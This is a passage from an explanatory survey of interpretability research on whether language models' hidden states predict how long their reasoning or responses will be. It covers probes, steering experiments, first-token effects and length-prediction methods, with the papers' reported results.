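Each row of $H$ is the hidden state for one question, and $Y$ lists the actual reasoning lengths. $W$ contains the probe's weights, and $b$ is a constant added to the weighted sum to give the predicted length. The first term in the formula is the total squared error. The second term, with $\alpha$ set to 10, penalizes large weights and pushes many of them to zero. This is called Lasso regression. Without the penalty, a probe with thousands of weights could fit accidental patterns in the training questions. The researchers fitted the probes on 90% of the questions and tested them on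 the rest.

The correlation between predicted and actual lengths was above 0.8 across model sizes, and the predictions improved in deeper layers. For a version of R1 built on Llama, a different model family, the correlation was about 0.84 in the later layers.

A correlation of 0.84 means that the probe can account for about 71% of the variance in length. How good that is depends on the ceiling set by within-prompt spread. In the earlier example with a ceiling of 80%, even a perfect forecast has a correlation of only 0.89, so a probe that reached 0.84 would be close to the limit. However, correlation ignores errors of scale. If the probe predicted twice the true length for every question, its correlation would be perfect but its forecasts would be useless for setting a budget.

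Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, had earlier found similar information in ordinary chat models. They tried to predict the length of the whole reply from the hidden states of the prompt, using prompts from two collections of user requests. In a separate task, they predicted how many steps a model would write when solving a mathematics problem. Their probe was a small neural network with one intermediate layer, which can also detect patterns that a linear probe would miss.

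The predictions correlated strongly with the actual lengths in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The correlations were weaker in the base versions of these models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. When Dong and colleagues fitted the network on one collection of prompts and tested it on another, its accuracy fell but the correlations stayed strongly positive, so the network had learned more than the quirks of one dataset. Predictions were also better for larger models within each family. Length was easiest to predict from the middle layers, whereas Sheng and colleagues got their best results from the later ones.

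Dong and colleagues had the models choose the most probable token at every step, which removed the variation in length between runs of the same prompt. For models that sample at random, they suggest predicting the average of about ten runs. Averaging ten runs cuts the variance within each prompt to a tenth, so in the example with the 80% ceiling, a perfect forecast could explain 98% of the variance. But a user pays for a single run, whose length is harder to predict than the average.

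### Detecting a hard question

Hard questions take longer, and their wording often reveals their difficulty, so a probe could predict length well by detecting difficulty. Suppose the average reasoning lengths for five levels of question are 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens, and that lengths within each level have a standard deviation of 1,000. If each level has the same number of questions, a forecaster who knows only the level can achieve a correlation of 0.82 between predicted and actual lengths, without being able to tell which questions within a level will take longer.

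*DyCon* (2026), which describes a method for controlling reasoning according to difficulty, uses reasoning length as a proxy for how hard a model finds a problem. The paper groups responses by length and finds that the longer groups are consistently less accurate. It treats this as a statistical pattern, not a reliable measure of each question's difficulty.

A model can also encode difficulty even if it does no long reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) fitted probes for difficulty at the last token of the prompt, in reasoning models and in matched models without reasoning training. It measured difficulty with item response theory, which estimates how hard questions are from the pattern of right and wrong answers. On coding questions, the probes could read difficulty about equally well in both kinds of model. Finding difficulty encoded in a reasoning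 model is therefore weak evidence that the model has planned its reasoning.

Other features of the question can have the same effect. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested, on a range of tasks, whether hidden states at the start of the reasoning predict its total length. On most tasks, the correlations were unstable and often low. The two exceptions were Parity and Subsum, where the reasoning usually grew in proportion to the input, so a probe could predict its length from the length of the prompt. On a third task, Cycle, the length of the reasoning depended instead on the path between two points in a network. The probes could not infer this from the length of the prompt, and they did poorly.

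These results make it less likely that models have a general way of estimating how long their reasoning will be. On Cycle, estimating the length requires finding the path, which is most of the work of solving the problem. The high correlations on MATH are compatible with these results, since wording, topic and difficulty can all help predict length there.

Sheng and colleagues also tried their probe on questions outside mathematics. They used a known attack to alter 100 ordinary requests so that each would provoke unnecessarily long reasoning. The probe predicted much longer reasoning for the altered versions, which could help spot such attacks before they use up computing time. But because the attack changes the text of the prompt, the probe might have detected those changes without the model having any estimate of the extra work.

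A fair comparison would give a second predictor the same prompt but no access to the hidden states. Merzouk and colleagues tried a control of this kind, using surface features of the question. If such a predictor does as well as the probe, the hidden states may still encode the length, but the probe's success shows only that they contain information about the question.

### Making reasoning longer or shorter

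Sheng and colleagues next looked for a direction in the hidden states that controls reasoning length. For each layer, they averaged the hidden states at the start-of-thinking token over all questions of a given difficulty. They then subtracted the average for the easiest level from the average for each harder one:

$$r_{i \leftarrow 1} = \frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{h \in D_i} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_1|}\sum_{h \in D_1} h$$

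Here $D_i$ is the set of hidden states for questions at level $i$. This gives four vectors, one for each of Levels 2 to 5. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was about 0.99 in the layers where it was highest. The vectors also got longer as the questions got harder, roughly in proportion to the extra reasoning the models wrote for each level. In the Llama-based model, the Level 5 vector was somewhat less aligned with the others, with similarities of 0.90 to 0.94 in a late layer.

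All four vectors start from the Level 1 average, which makes them more alike. If the five averages were scattered at random in a space with thousands of dimensions, any two of the vectors would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.5, but the measured similarity is far higher. The vectors also get longer as difficulty increases. If they were similar only because Level 1 questions differ from all the rest, their lengths would be similar too. A stricter test would compare the shift from Level 1 to Level 2 with the shift from Level 4 to Level 5, which have no average in common.

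Even a perfectly consistent direction would separate questions by difficulty, since that is how the researchers constructed it. To test whether it also affects length, they averaged the four vectors into a single vector $r$ and added a multiple of it to the hidden states:

$$h' = h + \lambda r$$

The researchers varied the steering strength $\lambda$ from −0.2 to 0.2 in steps of 0.05. At 0.2, the steering adds a fifth of the average difference between a Level 1 question and a harder one. They applied it at every layer and position, so the model received the same adjustment for each token it wrote.

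Negative steering shortened the reasoning and positive steering usually lengthened it, while the final answer stayed about the same length. The effect could be large. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the 7-billion-parameter version of R1 averaged 6,998 tokens without steering. At a steering strength of −0.2, the average fell to 1,022 tokens and accuracy dropped from 34% to 6%. At 0.2, the average rose to 8,380 tokens and accuracy rose to 40%.

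On easy questions, shorter reasoning did little harm. The 32-billion-parameter version of R1 used 2,253 tokens to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100. It correctly paired the terms to get −50, then checked the result by several other methods. With steering, it stopped after pairing the terms.

Sheng and colleagues report that moderate positive steering slightly improved average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems. The gains were largest on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students.

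| Model | Average accuracy, unsteered | Average accuracy, steered | AIME 2024, unsteered | AIME 2024, steered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 51.84% | 52.42% | 28.33% | 29.58% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.91% | 68.82% | 50.42% | 55.00% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.37% | 74.72% | 61.25% | 67.08% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 73.75% | 75.43% | 63.75% | 67.50% |
| QwQ-32B | 64.19% | 64.65% | 65.42% | 66.67% |

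AIME has only 30 problems a year, and each model attempted each problem eight times, so the 14-billion-parameter model's gain of almost six points amounts to 14 more correct attempts out of 240. The small gains in the averages are consistent across models, but they don't show that the unsteered models had allocated too little reasoning to each question.

Steering along this direction usually controls how much a model reasons, but it can also shorten reasoning when it should lengthen it, or add reasoning that doesn't help. On GPQA Diamond, the 14-billion-parameter model wrote less with positive steering, dropping from 6,366 tokens to 5,137 at a strength of 0.2. On a test of predicting what code will do, the smallest model more than doubled its reasoning, from 4,682 tokens to 10,482, but its accuracy fell from 9% to below 1%. Sheng and colleagues found that when this model wrote too much, it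 tended to stop following its instructions or run out of room for an answer.

### A push on the stopping probability

Steering changes length largely by changing when the model stops reasoning. Sheng and colleagues found that negative steering raised the score of the end-of-thinking token and positive steering lowered it. Steering affected this token much more than it affected randomly chosen tokens or the token that ends the whole response. Positive steering also made words such as "Wait" and "Hmm" slightly more likely, though the reported changes for "Wait" were smaller than one ten-millionth.

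This mechanism would work even in a model with no plan. In the die-rolling model, lowering the score of the end-of-thinking token by about 0.7 points at every step halves the chance of stopping and doubles the average length from 1,000 tokens to 2,000, even though the model still has no estimate of when it will stop.

Sheng and colleagues argue that the change in the end-of-thinking score results from planning rather than causing it. To test this, they multiplied the score directly by a fixed factor. Doubling it cut the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning from 3,393 tokens to 1,013, but the answer grew from 386 tokens to 5,795, and accuracy fell from 92% to 56%. Multiplying it by 0.8 lengthened the reasoning to 11,309 tokens and reduced accuracy to zero. By contrast, moderate steering with the difficulty vector left the models working normally.

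The test shows that the vector does more than this crude change to the stopping score, but the two changes are not closely matched. If the end-of-thinking token has a score of 30 when the model would normally stop, multiplying by 0.8 removes six points and cuts the odds of stopping by a factor of about 400. Adding or subtracting a small constant would be much closer to the effect of steering. If that changed the reasoning length as smoothly as steering does, there would be less reason to think the vector encodes a plan.

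As further evidence, Sheng and colleagues fed their vectors into the length probe, which in most cases returned a positive number of tokens that roughly matched the effect of steering. But the vectors point from easy questions to hard ones, and they trained the probe on a dataset in which hard questions have longer reasoning, so a positive result is close to what one would expect. Their formula also adds the probe's constant $b$, which should cancel out when calculating a change in length.

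The steering experiment shows that pushing the model along a direction measured before the reasoning starts can change how long the reasoning becomes. But the researchers applied the push throughout the run, so it could have worked entirely by influencing later decisions to continue or stop. The experiment therefore does not establish that the model normally uses that direction at the start to decide on a length.

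### Estimating what is left

In *Fuel Gauge*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the length while the model is reasoning and update the estimate as it goes. They propose that hidden states contain something like a fuel level, which starts full and runs out when the reasoning ends.

At each token, a small network with about 82,000 parameters takes the last eight hidden states from one layer of the model and produces a reading. In training, its target at token $i$ of a run with $N$ tokens is

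$$r_i = 1 - \frac{i}{N}$$

The target is 1 at the start, 0.5 halfway through and 0 at the end. The method then fits a straight line that starts at 1 and has slope $k$ to all the readings so far, and extends it to zero. The estimated length is $\tilde{N} = -1/k$. For example, if the readings have fallen steadily to 0.8 after 1,000 tokens, the slope is −0.0002 and the estimated total is 5,000 tokens.

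Yang and colleagues trained the network on reasoning from just 200 general-knowledge questions and tested it on harder ones. They measured error by adding up the absolute errors at every token of every run and dividing by the sum of the true lengths. On GPQA Diamond, the method compared with two simpler ones as follows:

| Method | Error, Qwen3-4B | Error, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fuel Gauge | 0.32 | 0.27 |
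| Always predicting the average length | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Similar network trained to predict the length directly | 0.49 | 0.58 |

Fuel Gauge's advantage was even larger on questions about videos. For these, the researchers trained the network on image questions, which led to much longer reasoning. The direct predictor's errors averaged at least 4.8 times the true length, while Fuel Gauge's averaged between 0.45 and 0.50 times. Fuel Gauge probably did better because the fraction of a run completed transfers between tasks more easily than a number of tokens.

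The method can help servers manage memory. A server stores information about every token the model has processed, and it usually reserves memory for this in small blocks as the text grows. Yang and colleagues used the estimates to reserve larger blocks in advance, which reduced the number of reservations for Qwen3-8B on GPQA Diamond from 533 to about 40.

Fuel Gauge provides little evidence that length is encoded before reasoning begins. The target for the first reading is 1 for every question, so the first reading cannot distinguish a short run from a long one. Fuel Gauge forecasts length from how quickly later readings fall. Its error scores also combine estimates from early in a run with those from near the end, when the remaining length should be easier to judge.

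Yang and colleagues propose that length is predictable from the prompt alone. Their main evidence is that models write more on benchmarks where they are less accurate, which is again the link between length and difficulty. They also describe reasoning length as following a Bernoulli process, which amounts to the die-rolling model. If real reasoning worked this way, the expected number of tokens left would never fall, and no gauge could track progress toward the end. Their gauge does work, which suggests that the stopping probability depends on how the reasoning is going.

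Yang and colleagues tried using the probability of the end-of-thinking token to estimate how much reasoning remained. This did worse than assuming an average length, because the probability stayed near zero until the model was about to stop. The hidden states therefore contain information about progress that the next-token probabilities don't show. Some of it may come from familiar signs of a finished argument, such as having reached an answer and begun to check it.

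The researchers also used the gauge to control reasoning by nudging the hidden state at each step in the direction that raised or lowered the reading. Length changed almost in proportion to the strength of the nudge, with correlations of about 0.99. They reasonably argue that this would not happen if the gauge had only learned to fit noise. But the nudges would have the same effect if the hidden state represented "the argument is nearly complete". Making an unfinished argument look complete could cause the model to stop, even if it had never estimated the total length.

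### How to tell a forecast from a plan

Researchers first need to rule out that probes only detect difficulty. They could test whether a probe predicts length among questions of the same topic and difficulty, and whether it improves on a forecast based on the question's wording. They would also need prompts that don't ask for a particular length. *LARFT* (2026) probes the hidden state at the first token of a response, but it studies models following length instructions.

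Comparing models would help separate information about the question from information about the model's own reasoning. Suppose one reasoning model tends to write long solutions to geometry problems and another tends to write short ones. If each model encodes a forecast of its own solution length, a probe on its hidden states should predict that length better than a probe on the other model's hidden states. If an ordinary chat model's hidden states predict the lengths just as well, the probe has probably found something about the question that any capable model would represent.

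Neither comparison can show that the model uses the forecast. To test this, researchers could repeat Ma and Rui's patching experiment with reasoning length in place of rhyme. They would take the hidden state at the start-of-thinking token from a problem that needs long reasoning, insert it into a run on a problem that needs little, and change nothing else. If the reasoning became longer, that hidden state must have contained some of the information that determines reasoning length.

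Replacing the whole hidden state could also bring over information about the other problem and disrupt the model's reasoning. It would be cleaner to change only the part that lies along the length direction. If this had no effect, the model might still be using a forecast stored elsewhere in the prompt, because it can attend to the question's tokens throughout its reasoning, much as Qwen3-32B attends to the last word of a line to find its rhyme. Researchers would need to try the same change across the whole prompt before ruling out a plan.

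Removing information is a better test than adding it. Ma and Rui point out that even a successful patch may show only that an artificially inserted signal can influence the model, not that the model normally reads it. If $u$ is a vector of length 1 along the length direction and $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state over many questions, researchers can replace each hidden state $h$ with

$$h' = h - \left[(h - \bar{h}) \cdot u\right] u$$

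This gives every question the same value along $u$ and leaves everything else unchanged. If the model relies on this value to set its reasoning length, removing it from the prompt should narrow the gap in reasoning length between easy and hard questions. If hard questions still get just as much extra reasoning, the length can be read from $u$, but the model does not need $u$ to set it.

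## How much is settled at the start, and how much along the way?

A forecast made at the end of the prompt can't account for the random sampling of tokens that follows. Researchers can measure how much this sampling affects the length of the reasoning by running each prompt many times. They can also measure how much a forecast improves when it is updated with the text generated so far.

### The same prompt, run many times

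Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Length Prediction*, generated 16 responses to each prompt with two chat models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. For a typical prompt, the responses differed from the median length by an average of 16 to 43 tokens, or about 11% to 18% of the median, depending on the model and the kind of task. Occasionally a response was much longer. For six prompts that the researchers picked as examples, the longest response was two to four times the median length.

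These long runs pull the mean upwards, so Wang and colleagues forecast the median instead. The median also gives the smallest average error, if error means the number of tokens by which a forecast misses. Raising a forecast from $a$ to $a+1$ changes the expected error by

$$E|L-(a+1)| - E|L-a| = 2P(L \le a) - 1$$

Raising the forecast from $a$ to $a+1$ tokens adds one token of error for every run of length $a$ or less and removes one for every longer run. Raising it therefore reduces the total error until at least half of the runs are no longer than the forecast.

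Wang and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the median length of 16 runs on each prompt from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the predictions were off by an average of 30 tokens on mathematics problems and 114 on chat prompts. Little of this error comes from random variation between runs, because taking the median of 16 runs removes most of that variation. The network therefore missed much of what the prompt determines about length, especially on chat prompts.

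Other measurements show a much wider spread. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) reports on 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The standard deviation of a prompt's response lengths averaged 1.09 times their mean, and the 90th percentile averaged 4.62 times their median. These figures would be about 1 and 3.3 for the die-rolling model, which has the same small chance of stopping at every token, so the chat responses varied even more than that model predicts. An exponential distribution, which closely matches the die-rolling model, passed a test of fit for only 10.7% of the prompts, while a distribution with a heavier tail passed for 93.1%.

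The paper attributes the heavy tail to differences between the paths a response can take. For example, a model that has started to write a long structured list rarely stops in the middle. Suppose half of the runs take a path with a 0.01 probability of stopping at each token, and the other half take a path with a probability of 0.001. At the start, the expected length is 550 tokens. Almost every run still going after 500 tokens is on the second path, so the expected remaining length rises to about 990 tokens.

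Reasoning models may differ in how much the length of their reasoning varies between runs on the same problem. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) concludes that DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller versions may solve a problem briefly on one run but need much longer reasoning on another, while QwQ and Qwen3 are more consistent. The evidence is indirect, because the paper measured how much of the reasoning was redundant. It also used at most three correct runs per problem.

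### Three forecasts for a four-token answer

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, compared forecasts made from the prompt with forecasts that a linear probe makes afresh at every token. They mainly used three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B. These models write out steps when they solve a problem but have no separate reasoning phase, so the researchers measured the whole response. If a response has $T$ tokens, including the token that ends it, the number remaining after token $t$ is

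$$r_t = T - t$$

They illustrate their three predictors with a four-token answer to the question "How old is the son?":

| Predictor | After token 1 | After token 2 | After token 3 | After token 4 | Average error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| True number remaining | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | |
| Constant median | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Countdown from the prompt | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5.0 |
| Probe at every token | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |

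The constant median gives the dataset's median everywhere. The countdown starts from the forecast of a probe that reads the hidden state once, at the end of the prompt, and subtracts one for each token. It falls at the right rate but never corrects its initial error. The probe that reads every hidden state can correct its earlier forecasts, so its forecast can also rise, as it does here from 3 to 4.

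### How much the question gives away

Merzouk and colleagues made their most thorough comparison with Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. To measure how much length varies for the same prompt, they ran each test question ten times and compared each run's length with the median of the other nine. The average difference was 34.8 tokens, or 30.0 when the median included the run itself. The lowest possible average error for a forecast from the prompt lies between these two figures. 34.8 is too high because the median of nine runs is a slightly noisy estimate, and 30.0 is too low because the median includes the run being compared.

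They also built a predictor that had no access to hidden states. It used the length of the question and the words in it.

| Forecast of total length | Average error (tokens) |
|---|---:|
| Constant median | 58.7 |
| Length of the question | 52.4 |
| Words in the question | 52.0 |
| Both | 50.5 |
| Linear probe at the end of the prompt | 42.3 |
| Median of nine other runs | 34.8 |

The probe reduced the error by 16.4 tokens, and the question's length and vocabulary alone reduced it by 8.2, about half as much. The rest of the probe's improvement could still come from the question, since a word count doesn't show how many steps a problem needs. But the hidden state does contain more information about how long the output will be than these simple features do.

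The random draws matter at least as much on these problems. Even a perfect forecast from the prompt would have an error of 30 to 35 tokens, more than half the error from always guessing the median.

In all 20 combinations of model and dataset, the probe at the end of the prompt beat the constant median. On the natural-language datasets, its error was between 57% and 88% of the median's. It did best when the prompt asked the model to count down from a given number, which fixes the length of the response. On that task, Llama's error fell from 150 tokens to 5.

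Probes that Merzouk and colleagues trained on counting tasks did not learn a general signal for length. On other datasets, they did better than always predicting the median in only 2 of 28 cases, both with probes trained on counting up and tested on counting down. Probes trained on natural language did so in 29 of 44 cases. A counting probe can succeed by reading the number in the prompt, which doesn't help predict how long an algebra problem will take.

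### Reading along the way

For Llama on GSM8K, the probe that read every token had an average error of 36.6 tokens, compared with 44.0 for the countdown and 70.2 for the constant median. These averages give every token equal weight, so long responses count for more than they did in the previous table. The probe beat the countdown by more than one token in 13 of the 20 combinations, came within a token of it in two, and did worse in the other five.

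The later text could still add information even if the probe only ties with the countdown or loses to it. The countdown uses the exact number of tokens the model has written, while the probe has to recover that number from the hidden state. A predictor that uses both the exact count and the hidden state might beat either one.

Most of the probe's accuracy comes from tracking progress through a response. Merzouk and colleagues trained another probe on the same responses but shuffled the target values among the tokens within each response. This probe could still learn which responses were long overall, but not where it was within them. Its error was 67.6 tokens, barely better than always guessing the median, compared with 34.5 for the probe trained on unshuffled targets in the same run. Like Fuel Gauge, the original probe may therefore rely on signs of how close the answer is to completion.

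### A jump at "Wait"

A good forecast of the remaining tokens should sometimes rise. In the multiplication example, the model reaches 408 and has a 73% chance of writing "Wait". Suppose the check that follows takes 100 tokens, including "Wait", and that stopping takes none. The expected number remaining is 73. If the model writes "Wait", 99 tokens remain, so the forecast should rise by 26, and if the model stops, the forecast should fall by 73.

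Merzouk and colleagues looked for this pattern in Qwen3-4B's solutions to GSM8K problems, because Llama-3.1-8B never wrote "Wait" in its 1,313 solutions. Qwen3-4B wrote it 55 times, in 45 of 1,287 solutions. The probe's forecast rose by an average of 72.8 tokens at these points, compared with a fall of 0.7 at similar points without "Wait". It rose at 95% of the occurrences, and the average rise was the largest for any of 7,938 different tokens.

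In the example the researchers chose, the forecast of remaining tokens rose from 71 to 277 at "Wait", but about 800 were left. All 55 occurrences came from the half of the solutions where the probe's errors were largest.

The rise may also be a response to the word "Wait" itself. The word usually comes before a long stretch of text, and appending it to a model's reasoning is a known way to prolong the reasoning. A linear probe could therefore learn to add about 70 tokens whenever it detects "Wait", whatever the problem. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't distinguish this from a forecast based on the remaining work. One test would be whether the jump is larger when "Wait" introduces a long correction than when it introduces a quick check.

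### What the probe leaves out

Merzouk and colleagues also steered Llama by adding the probe's direction to its hidden states at every position, in one layer, while it solved GSM8K problems. In layer 24, the average response grew steadily from 155 tokens at the strongest negative setting they considered usable to 283 at the strongest positive one. Without steering, the average was 227.

They chose this layer and range after trying others, and the effect was less orderly elsewhere. In layer 8, a moderate positive push shortened the responses. In layer 16, the same push made 67% of responses reach the 1,024-token limit. The researchers didn't measure whether the steered answers were correct or compare the probe's direction with a random one. They avoid calling their result planning because, like Sheng and colleagues' steering experiment, it doesn't show that the model uses the estimate when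 nobody intervenes.

Another limitation is that Merzouk and colleagues discarded every response that reached 1,024 tokens, since they couldn't know how long it would have become. For Llama, this removed less than 0.5% of the responses on GSM8K and the counting tasks, about 15% on MATH, and 31% to 37.5% on a set of problems that call for long reasoning. A forecast would be most useful for these discarded responses, but the experiment doesn't test whether a model's hidden states can be used to predict that a response will reach the limit.

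For hard questions, predicting whether a run will finish may matter more than predicting when. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) found that many of a reasoning model's attempts at AIME problems never reached a conclusion at any budget up to 10,000 tokens. The paper therefore trains linear probes on hidden states from early in the reasoning to predict whether a run will finish.

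### Changing only the first token

Some of the variation in length between runs starts with the first token of the reasoning. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, studied three smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, two based on Qwen models (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and one on a Llama model (8 billion). Almost all of their reasoning on GSM8K began with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First", and runs that began with "Okay" or "Alright" were much longer on average than those that began with "To" or "First". The difference persisted when the researchers made the models start their reasoning on each question with each of these words, so it isn't only due to harder questions attracting different openings.

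An opening could affect length simply by leading to different text. A run that begins with "First" may go straight into a calculation, while one that begins with "Okay" may restate the question. To test this, Liu and colleagues let a model write 200 tokens of reasoning, replaced only the first token, and had the model continue. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens the model wrote after those 200 on GSM8K.

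| Original opening | Continuation | Qwen, 1.5B | Qwen, 7B | Llama, 8B |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "Okay" or "Alright" | Unchanged | 1,461 | 1,019 | 1,348 |
| | Changed to "To" | 419 | 483 | 683 |
| | Changed to "First" | 525 | 347 | 666 |
| "To" or "First" | Unchanged | 48 | 43 | 47 |
| | Changed to "Okay" | 510 | 75 | 235 |
| | Changed to "Alright" | 496 | 62 | 194 |

One question asks how many goldfish a shop must sell to be 45% short of the price of a $100 tank if it earns 50 cents profit per fish. The 7-billion-parameter model had begun with "Okay" and spent 199 tokens restating the problem. In the original run, it then wrote another 659 tokens, repeatedly checking that the answer was 110. With "First" in place of "Okay", it reached 110 in 224 tokens. Two more attempts from the same edited text took 218 and 309 tokens.

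The edited text is slightly unnatural, because a model that begins with "First" would rarely go on as if it had written "Okay". But the models could still solve problems after the edit. When Liu and colleagues changed a long opening to "To", the smallest model wrote 71% fewer tokens from that point, but its accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%, so much of the extra reasoning on these easy questions was unnecessary. On the harder problems of MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, changing a short opening to "Okay" raised the same model's accuracy from 62.8% to 70.9%, and the reasoning that followed grew from 266 tokens to 2,260.

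The increase from 48 tokens to 510 is less certain than the decrease from 1,461 to 419. Most runs with short openings had ended before their 200th token, so the comparison covers only 165 of the 500 questions. A few very long runs could also account for much of the rise. The experiment allowed almost 8,000 further tokens, so if one run in 17 had used them all, that alone would have raised the average by about 470. However, when the researchers changed the opening after only 50 tokens, the smallest model also showed a large rise, from 118 remaining tokens to 744, and this comparison included all 500 questions.

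The effect is weaker for programming. On HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks, changing a long opening to a short one after 200 tokens reduced the remaining reasoning by only 5% to 13%, and the opposite change increased it by 23% to 59%. The effects on logic problems were larger but varied between models.

### Where the first token matters later

To see how one token can have such a lasting effect, Liu and colleagues compared the model's next-token probabilities after "First" and after "Okay", with the rest of the text unchanged. If $p_t^F$ and $p_t^O$ are the two sets of probabilities at position $t$ and $m_t$ is their average, the difference is

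$$J_t = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t^F \,\|\, m_t) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t^O \,\|\, m_t)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. $J_t$ is zero when the first token makes no difference to the next one. On the mathematics problems, the most sensitive 10% of positions accounted for 69% to 82% of the total difference. They were more common near the start but also occurred much later.

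At these positions, the models also attended more to the first token. Attention is how a language model draws on its hidden states from earlier positions. Liu and colleagues blocked attention to the first token only where $J_t$ exceeded a threshold. On the mathematics problems, this reduced the gap in length between runs that began with "First" and runs that began with "Okay" by 51% to 96%, although it affected fewer than a quarter of the positions. Blocking attention to the first token at every third position reduced the gap less. On HumanEval, however, blocking at every third position reduced it more for two of the three models.

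In another test, the researchers kept the first token and its attention but, at each sensitive position, sampled the next token from the probabilities the model would have produced with the other opening. Runs that began with "First" became 3.7 to 7.9 times as long when sampled from the "Okay" probabilities. The reverse change shortened "Okay" runs by 53% to 90%.

The first token therefore shifts the probabilities at later points, but sampling different tokens there can undo its effect on length. Liu and colleagues changed the sensitive positions as a group, so they can't say which ones matter most. All three of their models also learned from the same source model.

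### A random choice after the prompt

The model samples its first reasoning token after it has read the prompt, so a probe at the end of the prompt could detect how likely each opening is, but not which one the model will sample. Suppose that for a certain question "Okay" and "First" are equally likely, and that runs average 1,500 tokens when they begin with "Okay" and 300 when they begin with "First". A probe that predicts the overall average of 900 will be 600 tokens away from the average for whichever opening the model samples. A prediction made one token later can avoid that error.

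The law of total variance also applies within a single prompt. If $Z$ is the first token,

$$\operatorname{Var}(L \mid x) = \operatorname{Var}(E[L \mid x, Z] \mid x) + E[\operatorname{Var}(L \mid x, Z) \mid x]$$

The first term on the right is the variance that the opening accounts for, $600^2$ in the example. It would be zero if the model always began that question with "Okay", so how much the opening matters depends on how evenly a question's runs divide between the candidate openings.

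An opening like "Okay" is a little like the number that a budget-first model writes before its reasoning, because it stays in the text and the model can refer back to it much later. But it doesn't specify a length, and when two openings are both likely for the same question, the choice between them is due more to chance than to any estimate of how much reasoning the question needs. The hidden state before the first token may still affect length by making "Okay" more likely for hard questions. An encoded forecast could influence the reasoning in this way without fixing its length.

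### Forecasts that improve as the text grows

If early draws matter this much, a forecast should improve quickly once a predictor can read them. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations*, tested a predictor that makes a new forecast at every token. Its initial forecast uses the hidden states of the whole prompt and gives more weight to tokens where the model was uncertain about what would come next. If $H_i$ is the entropy at token $i$, a measure of that uncertainty, the weight is

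$$w_i = \frac{e^{H_i}}{\sum_j e^{H_j}}$$

For Qwen2.5-7B, this gave an average error of 103 tokens across three kinds of task, compared with 127 for a predictor that used only the prompt's last hidden state. A probe at the last position can therefore miss information about length that the model encoded earlier in the prompt.

One of the three tasks used reinforcement learning data with four responses to each prompt, and responses to the same prompt varied widely in length. When the predictor also used the hidden states of the response and updated its forecast at every token, its average error fell from 95.2 tokens to 80.9. Most of the improvement came within the first few updates, which is what we would expect if the opening words determine an important part of the length.

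Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, used a separate language model, which they trained to estimate how much text remains after each token. Because lengths can range from a few tokens to tens of thousands, they converted the remaining length into a number between −1 and 0:

$$G_t = -(1 - \gamma^{L-t})$$

With $\gamma = 0.997$, ten remaining tokens give a value of about −0.03, a hundred give −0.26, and a thousand give −0.95. This keeps very long runs from dominating the training. But converting an average value back into tokens understates the average number of tokens left. If half of the runs have 100 tokens left and half have 1,000, the average value converts back to about 309 tokens, although the true average is 550.

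Zhang and colleagues compared their method with the entropy-guided predictor on mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-7B had solved. They predicted the response length with each method from the prompt alone and again from partly written responses, and measured the error as a percentage of the actual length.

| Method | Error from the prompt | Error from partial responses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Entropy-guided predictor | 32.6% | 26.7% |
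| Length Value Model | 26.9% | 15.1% |

The error is relative to the number of tokens that remain, so the improvement during a run can't be explained by there being fewer tokens left, which would tend to shrink an absolute error. But the Length Value Model has its own hidden states, so its success shows that the text contains information about the remaining length. It doesn't show that Qwen2.5-7B encodes a forecast.

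Zhang and colleagues also report a much lower error for predictions from the prompt, 9.8% on mathematics, with a 32-billion-parameter version. The target in that test was an average over 64 runs of each prompt, calculated from the converted values. The larger model probably helped, but an average is also easier to predict than a single run.

The forecasts changed most at words that mark a turn in the reasoning. They tended to get longer at "wait", "think" and "try", and shorter at "therefore", "clearly" and "perfect". This extends Merzouk and colleagues' finding to other words, although a predictor could again have learned a typical adjustment for each word.

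The same forecasts can be used to shorten responses. At each step, Zhang and colleagues take the most likely next tokens, estimate how much text would follow each one, and raise the probability of those expected to lead to shorter responses. With one candidate token, there is nothing to choose between, and responses on MATH-500 averaged 637 tokens. With two candidates, they averaged 436 tokens, and accuracy fell from 55.8% to 52.8%. Allowing 128 candidates shortened responses only a little further, to 394 tokens.

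## Can a model say how much reasoning it will need?

Someone who uses a model through a company's service usually can't read its hidden states, so they can only ask it how long its answer will be. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2023) tried this with the chat models of the time in *Response Length Perception and Sequence Scheduling*. They told each model to estimate the number of words in its response on the first line, then respond to the request. They asked for words rather than tokens because the models estimated words more reliably.

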